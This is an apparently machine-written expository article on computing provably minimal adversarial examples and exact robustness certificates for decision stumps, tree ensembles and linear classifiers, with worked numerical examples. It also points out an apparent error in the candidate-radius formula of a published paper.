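# Provably Minimal Adversarial Examples for Tree Ensembles and Other Non-Neural Classifiers

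## Adversarial examples and classifiers built from thresholds

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified input but receives a different label. For example, a spammer may change a few words in a message so that it gets past a filter but still serves its purpose. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, where an imperceptible change to an image can change the predicted label. Other classifiers have received much less attention. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) could name only one earlier paper that attacked tree ensembles, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. That paper used a genetic algorithm to produce malicious PDF files that a detector would miss.

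Every split in a tree ensemble compares a single feature with a fixed threshold. For at least some ensembles, this makes it possible to compute the closest adversarial example and prove that no closer one exists, which usually takes too much computation for a neural network.

These models remain a standard tool for tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as loan applications or card payments. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) describe workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks, which mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring and fraud detection. The sample is too small to represent the whole sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting, a way of training tree ensembles, made up 32% of reported AI use cases, more than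 any other type of model. That share has probably fallen since, because generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary of the next edition by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

Trees are still competitive with neural networks on accuracy. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, conventional neural networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Across 1,815 small and medium-sized datasets, with every model at its default settings, the best boosted-tree model came first on 31.6%, the best conventional neural network on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

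### Scores, margins and distances

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1. The classifiers discussed here take an input x, which is a list of d numbers called features, compute a score F(x), and output the sign of that score. If y is the true label, the margin is the product y·F(x). A score of 2.5 gives a margin of 2.5 when the true label is +1 and a margin of −2.5 when it is −1, so a positive margin always means a correct answer. An attacker who wants to change a correct decision has to push the margin down to zero or below. (The case of exactly zero needs a convention. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, count it as a failure of the classifier.)

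"Close" also needs a definition, and four are common. We can illustrate them by comparing the input x = (0.5, 0.6), whose two features both range from 0 to 1, with two altered versions.

| Distance | What it measures | From x to (0.8, 0.2) | From x to (0.95, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.45 |
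| L-infinity | largest change to any feature | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The first altered input is closer under the L-infinity distance, but the second is closer under the other three. Which adversarial example is nearest therefore depends on the distance used.

The choice of distance models how hard different changes are for the attacker. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the L0 distance as favouring changes of any size to very few features, and the L-infinity distance as favouring small changes to many features. The L0 distance fits better when each edit takes a spammer effort, and different weights on different features can represent edits that are harder than others. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the L-infinity distance cannot rank altered inputs, because any change has a distance of exactly 1.

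### Stumps, trees and ensembles

The simplest threshold classifier is the decision stump, which looks at one feature and outputs one of two values:

f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[x_c ≥ b]

Here c is the feature's index, b is the threshold, and 1[x_c ≥ b] is an indicator that equals 1 when x_c ≥ b and 0 otherwise. The stump outputs w_l when the feature is below the threshold and w_l + w_r otherwise, so w_r is the size of the jump at the threshold rather than the output on the right-hand side.

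A decision tree chains such comparisons together. An input starts at the root, and each internal node it reaches compares one feature with one threshold to decide which branch it follows. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. A stump is a tree with a single comparison. The nodes of "oblique" trees test a combination of several features, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles seldom include these trees, partly because they take a lot of computation to build.

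A tree ensemble computes its score by adding the outputs of T trees:

F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_T(x)

Boosting and random forests are the two usual ways to train a tree ensemble. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree concentrates on the inputs that the current ensemble handles badly. With the exponential loss, which Andriushchenko and Hein use, the penalty on a training input is exp(−y·F(x)). Adding a tree f changes the penalty to exp(−y·F(x)) · exp(−y·f(x)). The first factor does not depend on f, so it acts as a weight on that input. An input with margin y·F(x) = 2.5 has a weight of about 0.08, while a misclassified input with margin −0.5 has a weight of about 1.65, about twenty times as much. Gradient boosting extends the idea to other losses, and Jiang and colleagues list XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as its main modern implementations.

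A random forest trains each tree independently on a random resample of the data and averages the trees' outputs. This average fits the same formula. If each tree outputs an estimated probability that the label is +1, we can subtract one half from every leaf's value and sum the trees' outputs. The sign of this sum is the forest's decision, because dividing by the number of trees does not change the sign. Any result that depends only on the sum therefore holds for both boosted trees and random forests.

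### Scores that are constant on boxes

Consider an ensemble of three stumps acting on the two features from before:

- one that outputs +1 when feature 1 is below 0.7 and −1 otherwise;
- one that outputs −1 when feature 2 is below 0.3 and +1 otherwise;
- one that outputs +0.5 when feature 1 is below 0.9 and −0.5 otherwise.

The thresholds cut the square of possible inputs into six rectangles, and the score takes a single value on each.

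| | Feature 1 below 0.7 | Feature 1 from 0.7 to below 0.9 | Feature 1 at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 2 at least 0.3** | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Feature 2 below 0.3** | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The input (0.5, 0.6) falls in the top left rectangle. If its true label is +1, the ensemble classifies it correctly with a margin of 2.5. Both altered inputs from the earlier table fall in rectangles with negative scores, so both are adversarial examples.

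Deeper trees also divide the input space into boxes. To reach a given leaf, an input must satisfy every comparison along the path, and each comparison bounds one feature from one side. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form a box with sides parallel to the feature axes, though the box may be unbounded in some directions. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so it lies in the intersection of those leaves' boxes. This intersection is also a box, and every tree's output is constant within it. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) calls the list of leaves a leaf tuple. K trees with N leaves each give N^K combinations of leaves, but there are many that no input can satisfy, for example because one leaf requires feature 1 to be below 0.3 and another requires it to be above 0.7.

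Boxes are convenient to compute with for two reasons. First, checking a tuple for contradictions takes only pairwise comparisons. If every two of its leaf boxes overlap, all of them share a common region, because intervals on a line that overlap pairwise always have a common point, and this applies to each feature separately. Second, the point of a box nearest to x is easy to find. Any feature of x that lies within the box's interval for that feature stays as it is, and any other feature moves to the nearer end of its interval. This takes time proportional to the number of features, and it works for all four distances because none of them increases when the change to a single feature shrinks.

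For the three stumps, this can be worked out by hand. Reaching the top right rectangle requires raising only feature 1, by 0.4. Reaching the bottom middle one requires raising feature 1 by 0.2 and lowering feature 2 by slightly more than 0.3, because an input exactly on that threshold still counts as above it. The bottom middle rectangle is therefore the nearest with a wrong label in L-infinity distance (0.3) and L2 distance (about 0.36). The top right rectangle is the nearest in L1 distance (0.4) and L0 distance (one feature).

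A hundred features with one threshold each already make 2^100 boxes, or about 10^30, which is too many to check one by one. Exact methods therefore need a way to avoid checking them all.

The boxes also disable the usual way of attacking a classifier. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input lowers the margin fastest. Inside a box the score does not change at all, so the gradient is zero. On the walls between boxes the score jumps and has no gradient, but the walls take up no volume. At (0.5, 0.6) every change of less than 0.2 to each feature leaves the score at exactly 2.5, and a gradient attack gets no hint of the wrong labels a little further out. (Gradient boosting owes its name to a different gradient, that of the training loss with respect to the scores.)

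The lack of a gradient does not protect these classifiers from adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted stumps in the standard way to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and the stumps misclassified only 1.7% of the test images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an exact computation showed that 99.9% of the test images were either already misclassified or could be altered to be misclassified.

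### Attacks, certificates and complete methods

One can ask two questions about a classifier and a correctly classified input. The first is whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius r. One exists exactly when the worst-case margin, the smallest margin among all inputs within that radius, is zero or negative. In the three-stump example, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.25 reaches only the top left and top middle rectangles, so the worst-case margin is 0.5 and no adversarial example exists within that radius. At radius 0.35 the ball also reaches the bottom middle rectangle, and the worst-case margin drops to −1.5.

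The other question is how far away the nearest adversarial example is. The answer is more useful because it also determines whether an adversarial example exists within any given radius. A method that can only test one radius at a time can approximate the minimal distance by binary search, trying a smaller radius if an adversarial example exists and a larger one if it does not. Kantchelian and colleagues aimed to compute the minimal distance. Andriushchenko and Hein later adapted their method to the simpler yes-or-no question, which was all they needed.

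They needed it to measure robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or would get wrong after some change within radius r. At radius zero, this is ordinary test error. Three kinds of method give information about robust test error.

A heuristic attack searches for adversarial examples, and anyone can confirm one it finds by running the classifier on the altered input. A failed search doesn't prove that none exists, so the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds is only a lower bound on robust test error.

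A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input. Methods that produce certificates often simplify the calculation, so they can fail to certify an input that has no adversarial example within that radius. Counting every uncertified input as vulnerable therefore gives an upper bound on the number of vulnerable inputs.

Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, an attack succeeds on another 200, and certificates cover 650. The classifier's robustness on the remaining 120 is unknown, so the robust test error is between 23% and 35%. A complete method finds either a certificate or an adversarial example for each of the 120, which gives the exact error.

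The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust test error can be too wide to allow a comparison between models. For handwritten digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, Andriushchenko and Hein cite a neural network whose robust test error lay between 7.95% and 19.32%. For their own boosted trees, which they had trained for robustness, the two bounds met at 12.46%. That value falls within the network's range, so either model could be the more robust.

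An upper bound alone can mislead even when no attack is involved. For normally trained boosted trees on the cod-rna dataset, with a radius of 0.025, fast certificates gave an upper bound of 47.1% on the robust test error, while a complete method found it to be 37.6%. Nearly a tenth of the test inputs were therefore safe, but the certificates couldn't prove it. However, the worst-case running time of complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the model, both for neural networks and for general tree ensembles.

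Zhang and colleagues, like many others, speak of bounds on the minimal distance, which reverses the directions and regularly causes confusion. In the three-stump example, an attack that returns (0.8, 0.2) gives an upper bound by showing that the minimal L-infinity distance is at most 0.4. A certificate for radius 0.25 gives a lower bound by showing that the distance is more than 0.25. The true distance is 0.3.

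## What makes an adversarial example provably minimal

For three stumps, comparing six rectangles by hand was enough to find the nearest input with a wrong label. Larger models need a precise statement of the problem, because the statement determines what a proof has to show. Kantchelian and colleagues call it the optimal evasion problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x) and x′ ∈ X

Here c(x) is the label the classifier gives to the original input x, d is the chosen distance, and X is the set of allowed inputs. The minimal distance is the greatest lower bound on d(x, x′) over all allowed inputs x′ with a different label. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) study the same quantity in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, from the point of view of a spammer who wants to get past a filter with as few changes as possible. They take it from Lowd and Meek (2005),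 who called it the minimal adversarial cost.

The minimal distance depends on X, the set of allowed inputs. Andriushchenko and Hein scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and allow only inputs in that range. The method of Kantchelian and colleagues can also handle features that exclude each other. If a fraud model has one yes-or-no feature per country, for example, a payment that comes from two countries at once is not a possible input, so it does not count as an adversarial example. Removing inputs from X can raise the minimal distance but never lower it. If the attacker in the three-stump example cannot change feature 1, the margin is always 2.5 or 0.5, so no adversarial example exists and the minimal distance is infinite.

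When there are more than two labels, the attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues searched separately for the nearest image classified as each of the nine wrong digits. The nearest adversarial example overall is the closest of those nine.

### The two parts of the proof

To prove that an adversarial example x′ at distance r is minimal, we run the classifier once to check that x′ has a different label, and we certify that no allowed input closer than r does. The certificate usually has to cover infinitely many inputs, so producing it takes nearly all of the work.

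A heuristic attack supplies only the example, which bounds the minimal distance from above, and a certificate on its own bounds it from below.

Having both bounds is useful even when they do not meet. If an attack finds an example at distance U and a certificate covers radius L, then Nelson and colleagues note that the example is at most U − L further away than necessary, and at most U/L times as far. In the three-stump example, the bounds of 0.4 and 0.25 show that the altered input (0.8, 0.2) is at most 1.6 times as far away as necessary. (The true factor is 1.33.)

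Research on neural networks still commonly reports verification and attack results separately. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the share of inputs that a verifier can certify and the share on which AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, fails.

### Searching by radius

Many complete methods only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. This is enough to establish minimality, which can be shown using H(r), the worst-case margin over allowed inputs within radius r.

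H never rises as r grows, because a larger ball contains every input in the smaller one, and adding inputs cannot raise the smallest margin. So if an adversarial example exists within some radius, one exists within every larger radius, and a certificate for some radius covers every smaller one. As r grows, the answer to whether an adversarial example exists within r changes from no to yes only once, at the minimal distance.

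Binary search, or bisection, narrows down the minimal distance by keeping a certificate at the lower end of an interval and an adversarial example at the upper end. Each test of the midpoint halves the interval, so shrinking a gap G to a tolerance η takes log₂(G/η) tests, rounded up. Going from a gap of 0.4 to one below 0.001 takes nine tests. Carlini and colleagues stopped at a tolerance of 0.001 when they bisected with a neural network verifier.

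A fixed tolerance can be too coarse when the minimal distance is small. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if that distance is 0.3, but matters a lot if it is 0.002. Nelson and colleagues mostly use a relative tolerance, which also does not depend on the units of the features. They test the geometric mean of the two ends instead of the midpoint, so the lower end must be above zero. If the ends start at 0.001 and 1, the search takes ten tests to get within 1% of the minimal distance.

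With either tolerance, bisection narrows the range containing the minimum distance but may not find its exact value. For the three stumps, bisection between 0 and 0.4 under the L-infinity distance produces certificates at 0.2 and 0.3, then adversarial examples at 0.35, 0.325, 0.3125 and so on. The upper bound approaches 0.3 but never reaches it.

Classifiers built from thresholds avoid this problem because their worst-case margin can change only at breakpoints, the radii at which one more threshold comes within reach. The three stumps have three breakpoints:

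| L-infinity radius | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 2.5 |
| from 0.2 up to and including 0.3 | 0.5 |
| above 0.3 and below 0.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 or more | −2.5 |

The margin turns negative immediately after 0.3, so the minimal distance is exactly 0.3. For an ensemble of T stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein observe that H has at most T + 1 constant pieces, so we only have to check a short list of distances. Since H never increases, we can run bisection over the sorted breakpoints, which takes about ten tests for a thousand breakpoints, and the result is exact.

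Under the L-infinity distance, the list is just as short for deeper trees, because a single threshold determines the distance to the nearest point of each box, but the yes-or-no test is much harder. Under the L1 and L2 distances, changes to several features add up, so the candidates are combinations of thresholds, which are finite in number but may be far too many to list.

### The linear classifier, worked in full

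For a linear classifier, both parts of the proof are short. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ. To change the label, the attacker has to choose a δ for which w·δ cancels f(x).

The dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*, measures how much a change of a given size can achieve. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it as the largest value of |w·v| over all changes v of size at most 1. It depends on how we measure size:

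- Under the L-infinity distance, the best change moves every feature by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under the L1 distance, the best change spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, and the dual norm is that weight's absolute value.
- Under the L2 distance, the best change is proportional to the weights, and the dual norm is their ordinary straight-line length.

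By the definition of the dual norm ‖·‖*, a change of size ‖δ‖ moves a linear classifier's score by at most ‖δ‖·‖w‖*. If ‖δ‖ is less than |f(x)|/‖w‖*, the score moves by less than |f(x)| and keeps its sign, so any change below this size is certified not to alter the predicted class.

For the other half of the proof, we need a change that uses its size as efficiently as possible. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula for a vector v of size 1 at which w·v equals the dual norm. Moving x by |f(x)|/‖w‖* along v, in the direction that opposes the current sign, brings the score to exactly zero. The two bounds meet, so

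minimal distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

Take f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and the input (0.5, 0.6), which has a score of 1.4.

| Distance | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Minimal distance | Nearest input with score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.4 / 7 = 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1.4 / 5 = 0.28 | (0.332, 0.376) |
| L1 | 4 | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 | (0.5, 0.25) |

The L-infinity solution changes both features equally, and *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also finds equal changes to be optimal. Its L2 distance is about 0.283, slightly above the L2 minimum. The L2 solution changes feature 2 by 0.224, which is more than the minimal L-infinity distance. The formula does not cover the L0 distance because it has no dual norm. If features can take any value, changing one feature with a nonzero weight far enough always changes the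 label, so the minimal L0 distance is 1.

The formula also assumes that the solution is an allowed input. The input (0.1, 0.9) has the same score of 1.4, so the formula again gives an L-infinity distance of 0.2, but the solution would be (−0.1, 0.7). If features must stay between 0 and 1, feature 1 can only fall by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3. Feature 2 must then fall by 0.275 to lower the score by the remaining 1.1, so the minimal distance is 0.275. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out that when inputs are bounded and b is large enough, a linear classifier gives every input the same label, in which case there is no solution.

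With several labels, each label has its own weights. Under the L2 distance, the nearest label is the one with the smallest score gap divided by the length of the difference in weights. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that this is not always the label with the second-highest score. For example, a gap of 1 with a length of 1 gives a distance of 1, while a gap of 2 with a length of 5 gives a distance of 0.4.

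*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) extends these formulas from linear classifiers to neural networks by replacing the score with a linear approximation around x. This produces an attack but no certificate, since the approximation can be wrong farther from x. For networks that are exactly linear within each of many regions, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) finds the nearest adversarial example inside one region at a time. Checking every region would give the exact answer, but there are too many to check, as with the boxes in a large tree ensemble.

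Nelson and colleagues generalise the problem to attackers who can only query the classifier. Suppose that the inputs with the original label form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. An L1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, each of which changes one feature by the full radius. If all the corners keep the original label, so does the entire ball, so a complete test at a fixed radius takes at most 2d queries. Linear classifiers meet the convexity condition, but the three stumps do not, because the inputs they label +1 form an L-shape. Under the L2 distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features even when the set is convex.

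### Unattained distances, zero scores and ties

The nearest input in the linear example has a score of exactly zero, so we need a rule for its label. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, assign +1 only when the score is strictly positive. Under this rule, an input labeled +1 changes label as soon as it reaches the boundary, but an input labeled −1 has to move past it. For that input, adversarial examples exist at every distance above |f(x)|/‖w‖*, but not at that distance itself. The minimal distance is then an infimum, a greatest lower bound that no adversarial example attains, rather than a minimum.

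Stumps have the same asymmetry, because an input exactly on a threshold counts as above it. Raising a feature to its threshold crosses it, but a feature being lowered has to go below the threshold. For the three stumps, the input (0.9, 0.6) attains the minimal L1 distance of 0.4. The minimal L-infinity distance of 0.3 is only an infimum, because feature 2 has to fall below 0.3 and there is no largest number below 0.3. "The minimal adversarial example" then means an example whose distance exceeds the infimum by as little as we like, and implementations add a tiny offset to produce one. If features can only take certain values, some input does attain the minimal distance, but that distance may change. When both features must be multiples of 0.05, feature 2 has to drop to 0.25, so the minimal L-infinity distance is exactly 0.35.

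The infimum of the distances to adversarial examples can be zero even for a correctly classified input. The three stumps give (0.85, 0.3) a score of 0.5, but lowering feature 2 by any amount changes the score to −1.5. Nelson and colleagues exclude inputs like this because no adversarial example is within a finite factor of a minimal distance of zero.

The rule for zero scores can change the minimal distance for stumps, whereas for a linear classifier it affects only whether some input attains that distance. Without the third stump in the example, the other two each vote +1 or −1, and the input (0.5, 0.6) has a margin of 2. The worst-case margin falls to 0 at an L-infinity radius of 0.2 and to −2 just beyond 0.3. The minimal distance is therefore 0.2 if a zero counts as a failure and 0.3 if it does not.

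The literature is inconsistent about whether a score of exactly zero counts as a successful evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues assign +1 only to strictly positive scores, yet when the original score is negative, their method accepts a score of zero as a success. Andriushchenko and Hein define a zero margin as a misclassification, but their pseudocode for finding minimal examples stops only once the margin is negative. Exact zeros are probably rare when the outputs are arbitrary decimals, but equally weighted votes produce them easily.

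The minimal distance is unique, but many inputs may share it. Under the L-infinity distance, once feature 2 has moved by just over 0.3, feature 1 can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8 without changing the distance. Two solvers can therefore return different examples and both be right, so comparisons between solvers should use the distances.

### Minimal for what, and compared with what

Every proof of minimality holds for one model, one distance and one set of allowed inputs. Retraining the model voids the proof, and changing the distance, including its weights on individual features, may void it too. Nelson and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a spammer might put a high weight on removing the link that the message is meant to deliver. An infinite weight fixes a feature, which has the same effect as shrinking the set of allowed inputs.

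Minimality in this sense is also stronger than local minimality, which requires only that undoing any single change restores the correct label. For the three stumps, the altered input (0.8, 0.2) is locally minimal because restoring either feature 1 to 0.5 or feature 2 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.5. However, the minimal L0 distance is 1, since (0.95, 0.6) changes only feature 1 and has a score of −0.5. An attack that removes unnecessary changes until none are left can stop at (0.8, 0.2) and miss this example, because reaching it requires changing feature 1 further.

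## Finding the minimal example for boosted decision stumps

For boosted decision stumps under the L-infinity distance, computing the worst-case margin splits into one small problem per feature. Andriushchenko and Hein used this to compute exact certificates and then to find provably minimal adversarial examples, without a general-purpose optimisation solver.

The original AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm, used stumps, and so did real-time face detectors. Boosted stumps are still a restricted kind of tree ensemble, as a reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper objected. Each stump uses only one feature, so the ensemble cannot learn a rule such as "high debt matters only when income is low", but this restriction also makes the exact calculation easy.

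The example from here on is an ensemble of four stumps acting on two features. The input is (0.50, 0.40), and its true label is +1.

| Feature | Threshold | Output below the threshold | Output from the threshold up | Output for (0.50, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.48 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

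The outputs in the last column add up to a margin of 1.35.

### One problem per feature

Each stump depends on a single feature, so we can group the stumps by the feature they use. Let g_k(z) be the sum of y·f(z) over all stumps f that use feature k, where z is that feature's value. The margin is then a sum with one term per feature:

y·F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d)

In the example, each term takes three values.

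| | Below the lower threshold | Between the thresholds | From the upper threshold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1** (thresholds 0.45 and 0.62) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Feature 2** (thresholds 0.30 and 0.48) | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The input starts in the middle column for both features, which gives 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35 again.

Now let the attacker change each feature by at most r. The worst-case margin H(r) is the sum of the lowest value that each term can reach:

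H(r) = min g_1(x_1 + δ_1) + … + min g_d(x_d + δ_d), where each minimum is over |δ_k| ≤ r

To see why this is exact, note that no input within the radius can have a margin below this sum, because every term is already as low as its feature can make it. One input also reaches the sum, namely the one that sets every feature to its own worst value. That input lies within the radius because the L-infinity distance limits each change separately. (Under the L2 distance this step fails, because a large change to one feature leaves less room for the others.)

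The argument depends on the score being a sum over features and the distance treating the features separately. The same reviewer called this the core reason the problem is tractable, and judged the theory novel but "not especially deep". That seems fair, but it also means the result is easy to extend. The same formula covers a deeper tree that tests only one feature, however many times, but not a tree that tests two different features, because the output of such a tree can depend on both at once.

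The argument still holds when the allowed inputs are restricted, as long as the restrictions apply to each feature separately. If features must stay between 0 and 1, we clip each feature's interval to that range. If they must be multiples of 0.05, we ignore any piece of g_k that contains no such multiple within the feature's interval. In the example, this second restriction raises the minimal distance to 0.15, at the input (0.40, 0.25). The argument fails when features exclude each other, because the worst value for one feature may rule out the worst value for another.

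We could also split the problem further by taking each stump's lowest output within the radius and adding these up, but the sum can be too low. At radius 0.12, the stump at 0.45 outputs −0.5 if feature 1 falls far enough, and the stump at 0.62 outputs −0.3 if feature 1 rises far enough, but feature 1 cannot do both. If the attacker can change only feature 1, the true worst-case margin is −0.2 + 0.55 = 0.35 at every radius above 0.05, so the input is safe. The stump-by-stump sum is −0.25 from radius 0.12 on, so it cannot certify the input at those radii.

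How much the exact calculation improves on the stump-by-stump bound depends on the model. For normally trained stumps on the cod-rna dataset, Andriushchenko and Hein report an exact robust test error of 42.8% and an upper bound of 44.9%. The gap was also about two percentage points on the diabetes data and 1.5 on the breast-cancer data, and the two values were the same on the other five datasets.

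### One sweep over the sorted thresholds

The remaining task is to find the lowest value of g_k on the interval from x_k − r to x_k + r. The function g_k is constant between thresholds, so a feature with m thresholds inside the interval has only m + 1 values to compare. Re-evaluating every stump for each value would take time proportional to m². Keeping a running total avoids this, because crossing a threshold from left to right changes g_k by y·w_r, where w_r is the size of that stump's jump.

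Andriushchenko and Hein's Algorithm 1 does the following for each feature:

1. Merge stumps that share a threshold by adding their jumps.
2. Keep the thresholds b with x_k − r < b ≤ x_k + r, and sort them in ascending order.
3. Start at the left end of the interval with a running total of 0.
4. At each threshold, add y·w_r to the running total, and remember the position where the total is lowest.

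The algorithm then adds up the features' contributions at the remembered positions. If the sum is positive, the algorithm has certified radius r. Otherwise, the remembered positions form an adversarial example.

Step 2 includes the right end of the interval but not the left, because an input exactly on a threshold counts as above it.

Step 1 merges stumps that share a feature and threshold because the algorithm could otherwise record a minimum that no input attains. Suppose two stumps on the same feature both have their threshold at 0.45, with jumps of −1 and +1. Their sum is constant, but without merging, the running total would dip to −1 between the two additions, and the algorithm would record this value as the minimum.

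At radius 0.09, for instance, feature 1 ranges from 0.41 to 0.59, which includes the threshold at 0.45. The running total starts at 0 and rises to 1.0 there, so the lowest point is the left end, where g_1 is −0.2. Feature 2 ranges from 0.31 to 0.49, which includes the threshold at 0.48. The running total drops from 0 to −0.3 there, so the worst choice is to raise feature 2 to 0.48, where g_2 is 0.25. The worst-case margin is −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, which is positive, so no adversarial example exists within radius 0.09.

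Each threshold belongs to one feature, so we sort it only once, and the total running time is O(T log T) for T stumps. The sweep takes only O(T) time, and the thresholds are the same for every input, so we can sort once per model and then certify each input in O(T) time.

### From certificates to the minimal example

The sweep determines whether an adversarial example exists within one given radius. To find the minimal distance, we track the worst-case margin across the breakpoints, which in the example are at 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12.

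| L-infinity radius | What has just come within reach | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| up to and including 0.05 | nothing | 1.35 |
| above 0.05 and below 0.08 | feature 1 below 0.45 | 0.35 |
| from 0.08 up to and including 0.10 | feature 2 at 0.48 or above | 0.05 |
| above 0.10 | feature 2 below 0.30 | −0.45 |

The breakpoint at 0.12 has no effect. It lets feature 1 rise to 0.62, where g_1 is 0.2, but lowering feature 1 can already bring g_1 to −0.2.

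At radii up to 0.10, the attacker does best by raising feature 2, and at larger radii by lowering it. An attack that kept its best change so far and only tried to raise feature 2 further would never find the label change.

Andriushchenko and Hein's Algorithm 2 turns the table into a procedure. It lists radius 0 and, for each threshold, a radius just large enough to cross it. It then runs the sweep at these radii in ascending order and stops at the first one where the worst-case margin is negative. The sweep at that radius also records where to move each feature, which gives the adversarial example.

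In the example, the search stops just beyond 0.10. The worst-case margin at radius 0.10 is 0.05, so no input at a distance of 0.10 or less has a different label. The input (0.449, 0.299), at a distance of 0.101 from the original, does have a different label, because its score is −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45. Shrinking the extra 0.001 brings the distance as close to 0.10 as we like. The minimal distance is therefore exactly 0.10, although no adversarial example attains it.

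The same reasoning works for any stump ensemble, because testing each candidate radius covers all the radii in between. If no candidate gives a negative margin, no change of any size does.

In code, the small offset needs a specific value. Andriushchenko and Hein call it ν and make it "as small as precision allows". If two breakpoints are less than ν apart, the search may skip one, but the example it returns is at most ν farther away than necessary. Rounding can erase an offset that is too small. The sample code in Andriushchenko and Hein's software release stores inputs as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000003 apart near 0.3, so a much smaller offset would leave feature 2 on its threshold. Moving the feature to the next representable number below the threshold avoids this.

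With T stumps there are at most T + 1 candidate radii, and each sweep takes O(T log T) time. The total time is therefore O(T² log T), as Andriushchenko and Hein state.

### A slip in the printed radii

The paper prints a formula for the candidate radii that does not match this description. For a threshold b and a feature value x, the printed radius is

|b − x| + ν · sign(b − x)

The formula correctly adds the offset when the threshold is above the input, since the sign is then +1. When the threshold is below the input, the sign is −1 and the formula subtracts the offset, so the radius falls just short of the threshold, although a feature being lowered has to go past it.

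With ν = 0.001, the printed formula gives these candidates in the example:

| Printed candidate | Threshold it belongs to | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.35 |
| 0.049 | 0.45 on feature 1 | 1.35 |
| 0.081 | 0.48 on feature 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.099 | 0.30 on feature 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.121 | 0.62 on feature 1 | −0.45 |

The search misses the label change beyond 0.10 and stops at about 0.12, which is 20% too far. It stops there only because the candidate for the threshold at 0.62, which plays no part in the adversarial example, is large enough to also cross the threshold at 0.30. With no larger candidate, the search can fail completely. For example, if there is a single stump with its threshold at 0.45 and the input is 0.50, the printed candidates are 0 and 0.049. Neither changes the label, so the procedure ends without an adversarial example.

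The likely cause is a misplaced absolute value. The signed change that crosses a threshold in either direction is (b − x) + ν · sign(b − x), and its size is |b − x| + ν. Using |b − x| + ν for every threshold fixes the procedure. It also handles an input exactly on a threshold. In that case sign(b − x) is 0 and the printed formula gives a radius of 0, even though the slightest decrease crosses the threshold.

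The formula appears in the main text, the appendix and the pseudocode, but the experiments may not have used it. The pseudocode has at least one other error that the program used in the experiments cannot have contained. It omits the factor y when it sums the features' contributions, so it would report every robustly classified input with label −1 as vulnerable. That is incompatible with the paper's robust test errors, which are as low as 3.6% for stumps. Those errors also come from tests at one fixed radius, so they do not depend on the candidate radii.

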